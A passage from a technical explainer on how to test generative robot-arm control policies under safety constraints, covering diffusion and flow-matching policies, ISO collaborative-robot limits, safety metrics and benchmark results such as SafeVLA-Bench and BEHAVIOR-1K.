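# Testing robot control policies that generate actions under safety constraints

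## What the policies are and what a test has to show

A robot control policy is a program that turns sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, into the motions a robot should make next. Many current policies for robot arms are generative, which means they sample motions from a probability distribution learned from recorded examples, much as an image generator samples pictures. Nobody specifies the motions in advance, so it is hard to predict what the arm will do near a person or a fragile object. Researchers have therefore begun to add safety constraints to these policies, such as a rule that the arm must not touch a certain object.

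In a small example from *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026), a robot arm has to pick up an apple and put it on a blue plate without touching a cup that stands in the way. The arm is a Franka, a seven-jointed robot common in research. Its policy was trained without the rule about the cup. Before a safety method is added, this policy is called the base policy.

### From demonstrations to motion

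The base policy comes from imitation learning. A person steers the arm through a task many times by remote control, and a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. In the simplest version, behavior cloning, engineers then train a neural network to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded observation. The number of demonstrations can be small. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, used 50 per task to train a real arm for jobs such as taking a block from a person's hand.

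A network that outputs one best guess can produce a path that nobody demonstrated. If half the demonstrators reach the apple from the left and half from the right, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average, a path up the middle. Sampling is meant to avoid this, because each sample can follow one route or the other.

What the policy samples is an action chunk, the short sequence of future actions that it outputs at one query. Sixteen actions for seven joints and a gripper come to 128 numbers. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced the method of producing such a chunk by diffusion. In training, the computer adds noise to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns to predict that noise from the corrupted chunk and the observation. To generate a motion, the computer starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps:

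A ← α(A − γ·ε(O, A, k) + fresh noise)

Here A is the chunk so far, O is the observation, k is the step number, and ε is the network's prediction of the noise. The factors α and γ are preset. Ten steps took 0.1 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

Flow matching also turns random noise into a chunk, but along a straighter path. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk a with random noise z of the same size to get x = t·a + (1 − t)·z, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture is noise at t = 0 and the demonstrated chunk at t = 1, and the direction from one to the other is a − z. The network receives x, t and the observation, and training reduces the squared distance between its output and a − z. To generate a motion, the computer sets x to fresh noise and takes N steps. At each step, it runs the network to get a direction v and updates x ← x + v/N. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman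 and colleagues, 2025) used nine steps. Only the initial noise is random, so the same noise and the same observation give the same chunk. A tester can therefore replay one draw with and without a safety method and compare the first chunk directly.

The arm usually executes only part of a chunk. In the hardware tests of Römer and colleagues, the diffusion policy predicted 16 actions of 33 milliseconds each, and the arm carried out six before the policy took a new observation and generated another chunk. The policy therefore received no new image for about 0.2 seconds. Stale observations do not always reduce task success. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that basing every single action on an observation several steps old worked at least as well as executing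 chunks. Stale observations could still cause failures if somebody moves a cup before the next observation, and tasks in which only the robot moves things would not reveal this problem.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy of this family that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple and place it on the blue plate". Its developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom to RT-2, a VLA that Google announced in July 2023. *π0* (2024) combined a VLA with flow matching. In its model, a vision-language network processes the pictures and words, and a separate set of weights, the action expert, generates the chunk. The apple experiment used the successor to that model, described in *π0.5* (Black,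 Brown and colleagues, 2025). Only 2.4% of the examples in the successor's first training phase came from mobile robots doing household tasks; the rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. Robots running the trained model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

### One route to the apple, or several

Bhattacharya and colleagues illustrate their problem with three routes to an apple, the most likely of which runs through an obstacle. Each route is a separate peak, or mode, in the policy's distribution, which makes the distribution multimodal. Several methods of enforcing a constraint depend on this property, because blocking one route helps only if the policy can generate another.

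Researchers disagree about whether trained policies have several modes. Chi and colleagues showed a diffusion policy that pushed a T-shaped block into place, sometimes going around it on the left and sometimes on the right. Pan and colleagues looked for the same behavior in flow policies. They picked moments where the choice of action was most open, drew many samples, and found that the samples formed a single cluster each time. They also replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the average should have been useless. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on a hard insertion task.

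*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the more useful result for a tester, because the training data were controlled. Ten diffusion policies were trained on the T-shaped block with exactly balanced clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations. Each policy was then tested in rollouts, where a rollout is one attempt at a task from start to success, failure or time-out. On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went in the same direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way in 50 rollouts. A denoiser computed directly from the demonstrations, with no learned network, produced both directions about equally often, so the second direction is lost in training rather than in sampling from noise. These measurements come from single-task policies, and a large VLA may retain more of the routes it was shown.

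The preferred direction also varied between training runs. A policy may therefore pass clear of an obstacle on the left only because it happened to learn to go right, and a test with the obstacle in one place cannot distinguish this luck from avoidance. Sampling about 50 action chunks from one fixed observation, before any obstacle trial, would show roughly how many routes a policy has and would take only computing time.

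### A cup that was never in the demonstrations

The safe set is the set of states or actions that satisfy the constraint. In this example, it contains every chunk whose motion leaves the cup untouched. A hard constraint must hold at every step, so one brief touch violates it. A soft cost is a quantity to keep low, with no threshold for passing or failing. Bhattacharya and colleagues use a soft cost to express a preference for keeping the gripper near vertical, as it should be when carrying a full cup.

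Behavior cloning does not train a policy to avoid objects that are missing from the recordings. The training error compares the network's output with the recorded actions in recorded situations. If no recording has a cup between the gripper and the apple, the error is no higher for a policy that would hit one. A scene with the cup is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the training data, so the policy's output there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

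Broad training did not fix this in the apple experiment. The base policy succeeded safely in 2 of 20 attempts, and in one filmed failure the arm clipped the cup and lost its grip. A simulated test by the same team separates skill at the task from obstacle avoidance more clearly. An arm had to take a cube off a shelf past obstacles that were new to the policy. The gripper reached the cube in 113 of 150 rollouts, but the arm collided in 120, and only 5 rollouts finished the task without a collision.

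Römer and colleagues report a larger gap between task completion and safety for policies working next to people. Without a safety filter (a separate component that checks each action and changes it if it is unsafe), the policies completed 79% of rollouts, none of them safely. Their safety rule is stricter than avoiding contact. In one task, the arm breaks it by moving at all while the space it could occupy overlaps the space the person's hand could occupy. The result supports the conclusion that these policies, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, did not learn safe behavior around moving objects. The team go further than this evidence allows when they take it as confirming that diffusion policies cannot learn such behavior from demonstrations alone.

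A policy cloned from expert demonstrations drifts. Each action is slightly off, so the robot ends up in a situation slightly unlike the recorded ones, where its next action is likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound. A policy that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its own. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes per rollout would be 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, but it can reach 10 in the worst case.

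The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The proof does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks, which accumulated less error in the paper's simulations. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid the exponential growth.

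This matters for safety methods because many of them create deviations on purpose. An arm that swings wide of the cup may end up in a posture no demonstrator used, with no recorded example of how to get back to the apple. Römer and colleagues saw this happen with a filter that pushed the arm away from a person, after which the policy often struggled to recover. For the same reason, Bhattacharya and colleagues ask that a corrected action be plausible as well as safe, meaning that the base policy would have been reasonably likely to produce it.

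### Three claims and the evidence for each

Safety has become a selling point for these models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest VLA as "enhancing dexterity, reliability, and safety". Testing a statement like this requires separate claims that the constraint held, that the robot still did the task, and that both will hold in settings nobody has tested. Research papers often fail to separate these claims too.

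To show that the constraint held, a tester needs a record of every step of every rollout, including failed ones, since an arm can knock over the cup and then time out. The record should not rely on the safety method's own estimate of the cup's position. In the apple experiment, a vision system estimated boxes around the obstacles once per rollout. If a box had been in the wrong place, the arm could have hit the cup while the method registered no violation. Checking each chunk separately is not enough either, because a safe chunk can leave the arm with no safe way to continue.

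A mathematical proof can replace many trials here if its assumptions hold. The guarantee in Römer and colleagues assumes that errors in the measured positions of people and objects are bounded, that those people and objects stay within limits on speed and acceleration, and that the arm follows its planned path closely. To support these assumptions, a test has to measure those quantities on the actual robot.

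An arm that stands still never touches the cup, so a test has to show task completion separately from safety. In the shelf test, one way of steering the policy away from obstacles led to a collision in just 1 of 150 rollouts, but only 48 finished the task safely. A test should therefore report the share of rollouts that finished the task safely, alongside the base policy's share in the same layouts. Base-policy runs without the cup also help, since they show how often the arm would have failed anyway. By itself, the combined rate for the apple does not distinguish collisions from missed grasps among the base policy's 18 failures. Success also needs an observable criterion. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp.

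The claim about untested settings takes the most testing to support, and is probably the easiest to make by accident. It needs trials that vary everything the claim covers, including where the cup stands, what kind of object it is, whether it moves, and which arm reaches for it. Gao and colleagues note that a change in the task, the surroundings or the robot's body can each make a learned skill fail. The apple results come from two layouts, with ten trials per method in each, and nothing in the scene moved. The base policy scored 2 out of 10 in one layout and 0 out of 10 in the other. Ten more trials in the first layout would make the estimate for that layout more precise but would give almost no evidence about performance in a third.

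Researchers have tested policies in new places, but these tests may show only whether the robot finishes its job, not whether it obeys the safety constraint. Black and colleagues observe that researchers typically evaluate VLAs in surroundings close to the training data, and their own trials in unfamiliar homes are a real advance on that. Still, an arm can clean a kitchen and touch something fragile on the way. The guarantee that Römer and colleagues prove holds in any room where the sensor errors and speeds stay within its limits, but it covers only the constraint. Only new trials can show whether the arm would still finish its job there.

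## Defining the constraint and choosing the measures

Before a test can count violations, its designers have to turn a rule such as "do not touch the cup" into a condition that a computer can check at every time step. The threshold they choose can change the result a great deal. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks and scored the same kitchen rollouts under several force limits. On average, 49.1% of the rollouts counted as safe with a limit of 200 newtons, and 76.8% with a limit of 500 newtons.

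### From joint limits to spilled drinks

The simplest constraints concern the arm alone. Each joint has a lowest and a highest permitted angle, and a largest permitted change per step:

q_min ≤ q(t) ≤ q_max and |q(t+1) − q(t)| ≤ v_max

Here q(t) is the list of commanded joint angles at step t. The angle limits are fixed, but the angles that the speed limit allows depend on the arm's current position, so the set of safe next actions changes as the arm moves. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took both limits from the extremes in the demonstrations, but used the manufacturer's angle limit where it was stricter. Policies trained on those demonstrations still broke the limits. Without a safety method, a π0.5 policy stayed within the angle limits at only 51.4% of steps, averaged over four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

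A collision constraint requires measuring a distance. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a robot from hitting itself by requiring e(q) − d ≥ 0, where e(q) is the smallest gap between two parts of the robot and d is a safety margin. The same formula can keep the robot from hitting a cup if the computer knows where the cup is. A tester who only wants to know whether the arm hit something can log contacts instead.

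Some contact is acceptable, though. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that a robot may touch the mattress when it takes something off a bed, or may have to push one object aside to reach another. They prefer to count consequences, such as a dropped or displaced object. Counting consequences makes sense for furniture, but it works less well for a wine glass, which an arm can knock repeatedly without breaking, and it is wrong for a person whom the arm should not touch at all.

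Limits on smoothness usually apply to acceleration or to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Fan and colleagues record both but don't use them to judge safety. Their simulated scenes contain no people, and their logs don't include the payloads and stopping distances needed to tell whether a fast motion was dangerous.

Spilling is harder to express as a formula, because most simulators do not model liquid well. Fan and colleagues use tilt instead, counting a rollout as unsafe if a held object tips more than 15° from its starting orientation while it is at least 5 cm up. They exempt sealed cartons and a task in which the robot has to tip a wine bottle into a rack. Rasouli and colleagues set their limit at 30° and check whether the robot put the object down upright. The angle at which a drink spills depends on how full the cup is and how suddenly the arm stops, so neither limit marks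 it. A tester with a real arm could fill the cup to a marked line and weigh it before and after.

The two teams also set different limits on how far objects may move. Fan and colleagues allow 5 mm for an object that is not part of the task, while Rasouli and colleagues allow 10 cm for supporting objects, such as a chopping board. Their violation rates therefore cannot be compared.

### When a person is within reach

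Industry already has two main ways to define safety constraints that protect people. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually cited as ISO/TS 15066, describes both. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough that a person cannot reach it while it is moving. Under power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot must not press or strike harder than the body part it touches can tolerate.

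The separation distance depends on how long the arm takes to stop. Suppose a person walks toward an arm at 1.6 meters per second, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.64 meters in those 0.4 seconds. If the arm was moving toward the person at 0.5 meters per second and brakes evenly, it covers another 0.125 meters. The arm therefore has to begin reacting when the gap is about 0.77 meters, plus an allowance for errors in the measured positions.

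Limiting the energy of a contact limits the arm's speed. An arm with effective mass m and speed v has kinetic energy K = ½mv². A body part behaves roughly like a spring, so if it has stiffness k and can tolerate a force F, it can absorb energy U = F²/(2k). With illustrative values of F = 200 newtons and k = 50,000 newtons per meter, U is 0.4 joules. If the arm's effective mass is 5 kg, the condition K ≤ U limits its speed to √(2 × 0.4 / 5) = 0.4 meters per second.

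The effective mass, unlike the arm's weight, changes with the arm's posture and direction of motion, so the permitted speed changes too. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these constraints, shows this for different body regions. The review also criticizes the condition K ≤ U as too strict, because the body absorbs only part of the robot's energy. If the body part in the example also has an effective mass of 5 kg and is free to recoil, the mass used in the calculation becomes 1/(1/5 + 1/5) = 2.5 kg, and the permitted speed rises to 0.57 meters per second. The lower speed is still correct for a hand trapped against a table, because the hand cannot recoil.

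According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, many papers since 2016 mention a kinetic energy limit without giving its value. The filter that Römer and colleagues tested also uses energy limits. Anyone judging such a test needs to know the limit in joules, the body part it protects and how the team calculated the effective mass.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, including both modes. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it, while the annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it is guidance. The method for power and force limiting is a new mandatory requirement, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes, but the pain thresholds for 29 body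 regions are still guidance, as they were in 2016. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the revised Part 1 also adds a test for the maximum force that certain robots can exert.

The revision no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, ISO explains, only an application can be validated as collaborative. An application includes the task program and the workpiece as well as the arm, so a test with a sponge in the gripper does not validate the same policy for handling a knife. Validation is especially demanding when a generative policy serves as the program, because it can produce a different motion on every run.

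These documents do not cover homes. The 2016 specification covers only industrial robots, and the revised Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes settings to which the public or non-working adults have access. A team testing a kitchen robot can use the physics in these documents but cannot claim compliance. Fan and colleagues took their 200-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066, which concerns contact with people, and applied it to contact with furniture. They describe it as a stand-in rather than a certification threshold.

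### Twelve measures and their blind spots

Once the constraint is fixed, a tester can summarize the same rollouts in many ways. In the table, "all" means every rollout, including failed ones.

| Measure | Formula | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | finished rollouts / all | Anything that happened on the way |
| Safe success rate | rollouts finished with no violation / all | Whether the other rollouts were harmless or dangerous |
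| Collision avoidance rate | rollouts without a collision / all | An arm that never moves scores 100% |
| Share of unsafe time steps | steps in violation / all steps | How many rollouts had a violation, and how bad it was |
| Violations per second | number of violations / seconds of operation | Which constraint failed, and by how much |
| Success-but-unsafe rate | rollouts finished with a violation / all | Violations in failed rollouts |
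| Severity | mean over all rollouts of the worst violation, scaled from 0 to 1 | How often and how long the violation occurred |
| Stalling rate | unfinished rollouts in which the arm stopped making progress / all | Slow progress that never quite stops |
| Size of the correction | mean distance between the policy's action and the executed one | Rare, very large corrections |
| Plausibility | log-probability of the executed action under the base policy | Whether the action was safe or useful |
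| Jerk | (T³ / v_peak²) × ∫ jerk² dt, for a motion of duration T and peak speed v_peak | Smooth motion into an obstacle |
| Latency | time from observation to command | Occasional long delays, if only the mean is given |

Success rate is the sum of the safe success rate and the success-but-unsafe rate, so any two of them determine the third. The success-but-unsafe rate can mislead when reported alone, because it falls both when a policy becomes safer and when the policy finishes fewer tasks. Dividing it by the success rate corrects for the number of tasks finished and gives the share of successes that were unsafe.

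A policy can look much safer when safety is measured per step rather than per rollout. If each of 100 rollouts lasts 300 steps and has a single unsafe step, 99.7% of steps are safe but no rollout is safe throughout. A rate per step can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is. Several of the angle limits that Ma and colleagues used are zero, so an overshoot of a thousandth of a radian makes a step unsafe. Their figure of 51.4% does not show how many of the violations were that small.

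The total number of violations per second can also hide differences between constraints. On a real humanoid robot, Muraccioli and colleagues measured 10.04 violations per second from a walking policy alone and 0.80 with a safety filter. Almost all of the improvement was in torque limit violations, which fell from 8.97 per second to none. Joint speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80, and a second version of the filter raised them to 1.32. The total also adds up violations across all joints, so it is not comparable between a humanoid and a seven-joint arm. A report should state whether a violation lasting ten samples counts once or ten times.

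Severity needs a way to measure how far a rollout was from the limit. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the contact force F(t) is always below 200 newtons". Such a rule has a robustness, written ρ, which is the smallest margin at any step:

ρ = min over t of (200 − F(t))

A peak of 150 newtons gives ρ = 50, and a peak of 260 gives ρ = −60. A negative value means a violation. Robustness in newtons cannot be compared with robustness in degrees, so Fan and colleagues convert each violation to a depth between 0 and 1:

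d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / (severe value − threshold))

They set the severe value for force at 400 newtons. A peak of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, and a peak of 300 newtons has a depth of 0.5. Any peak of 400 newtons or more has a depth of 1, so a hard knock and a destructive one can have the same depth. Each rollout receives the depth of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the mean over all rollouts.

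The severe values are partly arbitrary. For force, Fan and colleagues doubled the threshold, using the ratio in ISO/TS 15066 between the limits for brief impact and sustained pressure. For tilt, they chose 30°, based on a cup of water spilling, and for joint torque they simply doubled the cap. A depth of 0.5 therefore does not mean the same amount of harm for tilt as for force. Any contact between two parts of the arm scores 1, however light.

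### Ten rollouts, scored five ways

In this invented example, two policies each make five attempts to take a box off a shelf. Every rollout lasts 100 steps, and pressing on the shelf with more than 200 newtons counts as a collision.

| Rollout | Finished? | Peak force on shelf | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | 0 N | 0 |
| A2 | yes | 0 N | 0 |
| A3 | yes | 220 N | 1 |
| A4 | yes | 220 N | 1 |
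| A5 | yes | 220 N | 1 |
| B1 | yes | 0 N | 0 |
| B2 | yes | 0 N | 0 |
| B3 | yes | 0 N | 0 |
| B4 | no, stalled | 0 N | 0 |
| B5 | no, jammed | 400 N | 60 |

Policy A briefly hits the shelf in three rollouts and always gets the box. Policy B usually avoids the shelf, but in one rollout it jams the arm against the shelf for more than half the duration.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
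| Success rate | 100% | 60% | A |
| Collision avoidance rate | 40% | 80% | B |
| Safe success rate | 40% | 60% | B |
| Share of unsafe time steps | 0.6% | 12% | A |
| Violation Severity Index | 0.06 | 0.20 | A |

Either team could publish a table in which its own policy wins. If the limit is a hard constraint, the safe success rate should be the main measure, and B is ahead on it. But anyone choosing between the policies would also want to know about rollout B5, the most dangerous of the ten, which counts the same in the safe success rate as the harmless stall in B4. Testers should choose the main measure before the trials and publish the list of individual rollouts.

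### Success and safety in SafeVLA-Bench

Such reversals also occur in real results. Fan and colleagues scored 24 policies in 22,500 simulated rollouts. Eighteen of the policies ran on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for a Franka arm, and nine ran on kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with three policies appearing in both. The team did not change the tasks or retrain any policy. They recorded forces and positions during each rollout and checked them afterwards against up to eight constraints:

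- force between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, and at any contact (200 newtons each)
- movement of objects that are not part of the task (5 mm)
- tilt of a held object (15°) and downward slip in the gripper (2 cm)
- joint torque (87 newton-meters) and contact between parts of the arm

Fifteen of the LIBERO policies finished more than 90% of their rollouts, and all fifteen broke a constraint in 18% to 28% of them. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. The table shows some of the policies. Its safe success column is the success rate minus the success-but-unsafe rate.

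| Policy | Success | Rollouts with no violation | Success but unsafe | Safe success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 80.6% | 0.104 |
| LIBERO: π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| LIBERO: GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 70.2% | 0.169 |
| LIBERO: OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% | 0.174 |
| Kitchen: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 0.233 |
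| Kitchen: RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 34.4% | 0.222 |
| Kitchen: π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 0.318 |

GR00T-N1.7 finishes far more tasks than OpenVLA-7B but has more unsafe rollouts. Among the nine policies tested in the kitchens, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first by success and sixth by the share of rollouts with no violation. π0 has the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens but the most severe violations. Fan and colleagues conclude that higher success does not bring safety. The safe success results are less negative than this suggests, since Xiaomi-Robotics-1 again ranks first among the kitchen policies and GR00T-N1.7 again ranks above OpenVLA-7B. Better policies completed more tasks safely but also more tasks unsafely, which a leaderboard based on success alone would not show.

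Across the benchmark, success and safety are only loosely related when task difficulty is held constant. In about two-thirds of the policy pairs compared within a group of tasks, the policy with the higher success rate was also safer. A violation occurred in 58% of failed rollouts, compared with 22% of successful ones.

Some violations may be caused by the task or the threshold rather than the policy. When the task was to move an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of all nine policies violated a constraint. Either the policies share a flaw or the task cannot be done without a forbidden contact. Before attributing the violations to a policy, a tester can have a person steer the arm carefully through the task and check whether that demonstration passes.

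Fan and colleagues also tested whether the rankings depend on the thresholds. They report good agreement under moderate changes, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. In 33 of the 90 comparisons included in that average, the new threshold changed no score, for instance because no joint came near its torque limit. In all five groups of tasks, raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons changed which policy had the best safety rate. The finding that successful rollouts are often unsafe is much better supported than any policy's exact rank.

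Force is the least reliable measurement. The typical force violation on LIBERO lasted a single 50-millisecond step, and simulators do not reliably reproduce the height of such short peaks. Counting only forces that stayed above the limit for two consecutive steps eliminated 64% of the LIBERO force violations. Even so, the fifteen most successful LIBERO policies still broke a constraint in 10% to 22% of rollouts. Violations involving moved objects are less ambiguous, because a pushed object typically stayed out of place for more than two seconds.

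A small hardware pilot supports the same conclusion. The team trained SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, on 200 demonstrations for an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints and a gripper. The arm had to put one of four packages into a box, with ten attempts per package. It succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, but four of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell before the intended release and still ended up in the box.

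The pilot confirms that unsafe successes happen on a real arm, but it does not check the simulated rates. The SO-101 had no usable force sensor, so the team could not score force, the most common violation in the simulated kitchens, and scored only slipping and displaced objects. One author judged each video once, by eye, without applying the 5 mm and 2 cm thresholds.

Fan and colleagues then used their scores as training data. They ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting positions on one LIBERO suite. Of the 1,600 rollouts, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those successes were unsafe, nearly always because the arm had pushed another object. The team formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same start, and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred example in a pair and less likely to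 produce the other.

On 200 test rollouts from new starting positions, the share with no violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The figures after training are averages over three runs, in which 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% of rollouts had no violation. Quoting only the best run would raise the apparent gain from 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points. Further training on randomly chosen safe successes, without pairs, raised the share with no violation to 86.0% in a single run.

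The improvement is probably real, since all three runs beat the base policy on the same test positions. But the checks that measured it also supplied the training labels, so it does not show that the arm became gentler in ways the checks miss. The same base policy on the same suite had a safety rate of 75.5% in the main benchmark, compared with 85.0% here. The different starting positions and time limit changed the rate by more than the training did, so a before-and-after comparison is meaningful only if both tests use the same starting positions and time limit.

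### Partial credit in BEHAVIOR-1K

Long household jobs need different measures because policies rarely finish them. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, such as preparing a lunch box. Its standard measure, the Q-score, gives partial credit equal to the share of a task's sub-goals that are satisfied at the end. A robot that drops a mixer and then puts it in the cupboard still receives full credit for the mixer.

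Rasouli and colleagues propose two stricter scores. The first, sQ, gives credit for a sub-goal only if the robot also placed the object properly and handled it safely:

sQ = (1/N) × Σ gᵢ·pᵢ·hᵢ

Here g is 1 if the sub-goal is satisfied, p is 1 if the object is upright where that matters, and h is 1 if the robot did not drop or mishandle the object. In one example, the robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three away but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the door open. The run's Q-score is 3/4 and its sQ is 2/4.

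The second score, seQ, adds M sub-goals for supporting objects such as tables and chopping boards. Each of these starts with full credit and loses it if the object falls or moves more than 10 cm:

seQ = (Σ gᵢ·pᵢ·hᵢ + Σ sⱼ) / (N + M)

In a lunch-box task with six ordinary sub-goals and two supporting objects, a robot that meets four sub-goals and drops the chopping board scores (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.625.

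Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies from a 2025 competition on 20 tasks. The winner, RLC, averaged 0.256 on the Q-score and 0.239 on sQ. The runner-up, Comet, averaged 0.192 and 0.173. The penalties look small mainly because the robots failed so often, and sQ doesn't penalize a dropped object if its sub-goal failed anyway. When Comet cooked bacon, it committed 4.8 violations involving target objects per attempt, but its Q-score and sQ were both 0.057. The separate violation counts, which they also report, are therefore more informative than sQ.

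A more serious flaw is that seQ rewards doing nothing. RLC satisfied no sub-goals when cooking cabbage, but its seQ was 0.389 because most of the supporting objects stayed in place. Rasouli and colleagues also calculate what seQ would have been if the robot had disturbed no supporting object, which for this task is 0.556. A robot that never moved would have received that score and beaten RLC, so seQ should not be used on its own to rank policies. The difference between the two scores, 0.167, is a fair measure of the disturbance RLC caused.

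### Side effects of a safety method

A safety method can satisfy every constraint and still degrade the policy, so a test also needs to measure how the method changes the robot's behavior. Stalling is the most obvious side effect. A test can count a rollout as stalled if the robot did not finish the task and its gripper moved less than 1 cm during the last five seconds. Fan and colleagues used a simpler check and counted rollouts in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of their 81 combinations of policy and task group, and the rate never exceeded 7.2% in the others, so inactivity does not explain their safety rates. Their check would miss an arm that picks up the apple and then freezes in front of the cup.

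The apparent size of a filter's correction depends on which quantity is measured. Muraccioli and colleagues compared two versions of their filter on the humanoid. One changed the policy's torques by 2.6 newton-meters on average and the other by 12.4, which makes the first look much gentler. But the changes in joint acceleration were almost equal, at 705 and 699 radians per second squared. Each version minimizes the change in one of these quantities, so a team could pick the measure that favors its own method. A correction of zero is also not a good sign if the policy was about to make the robot hit something.

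A small correction also doesn't guarantee a plausible action. If the base policy might pass a cup on either side, switching sides is a large change that still gives a plausible action, while a smaller change can end halfway between the two routes, at the cup. The direct measure of plausibility is log p(a | o), the log-probability that the base policy assigns to the executed chunk a, given the observation o. Because this takes a lot of computation for a diffusion or flow policy, a rough substitute is to sample many chunks from the base policy at the same observation and measure the distance from the executed chunk to the nearest sample.

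Ma and colleagues instead compare the whole set of generated chunks with the demonstrators' chunks. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity function k that is high for chunks that are close together:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are generated chunks, and y and y′ are demonstrated ones. The result is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. In a shoe-placing task, two differently trained versions of their method both kept every step within the joint limits, but one had a discrepancy of 0.002 and succeeded in 98% of rollouts, while the other had 0.030 and succeeded in 3%. The measure detected a ruined policy that the safety rate had missed. It is less suitable for obstacle tests because the demonstrators never had to avoid the cup, so a sensible detour around it counts as a deviation.

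The same two versions also differed in jerk. Ma and colleagues report the negative logarithm of the jerk formula in the table, so higher values mean smoother motion. The versions scored −17.2 and −24.6. Low jerk is desirable when the arm carries a full cup, but it should not be a target in every rollout, because an emergency stop is jerky and may be necessary.

Latency matters most when something in the scene moves. Muraccioli and colleagues' filter took 0.35 milliseconds on average, well within the 2.5 milliseconds between commands. The mean is not enough for a safety claim, so a test should also report the longest delay and the share of commands that came late. Delays also increase the required separation distance. If a person approaches at 1.6 meters per second, every extra 100 milliseconds before the arm reacts adds 16 centimeters to the gap it has to keep, even if the arm is standing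 still.

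## Testing constraints applied while actions are being generated

An engineer can enforce a constraint that comes up only after training, such as avoiding a cup left on the table, by changing how the computer samples actions from the policy. The network stays the same, so one policy can work under a different constraint in each scene.

An ideal sampler would never produce unsafe chunks and would produce safe ones in the same relative proportions as the base policy. If the policy passes the cup on the left in 70% of draws, passes it on the right in 20% and hits it in 10%, the ideal sampler passes on the left in 78% and on the right in 22%. The methods below differ in how close they get to this and how long they take.

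### Rejection, projection and guidance

Rejection sampling draws complete chunks until one satisfies the constraint. With unlimited time, it produces exactly the ideal distribution. But if only 2% of chunks are safe, it needs 50 draws on average, and with a limit of 100 draws it fails to find a safe chunk 13% of the time. If all 15 queries in a rollout were that hard, 88% of rollouts would reach the limit without a safe chunk at least once.

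Projection needs only one draw. The computer replaces the drawn chunk a with the nearest chunk in the safe set C:

P(a) = the a′ in C that minimizes ‖a′ − a‖

"Nearest" means closest in distance between lists of numbers, such as joint angles, regardless of what the policy would do. For example, a chunk that passes through the cup just left of its center moves to the cup's left edge, even if the gripper can no longer reach the apple from there.

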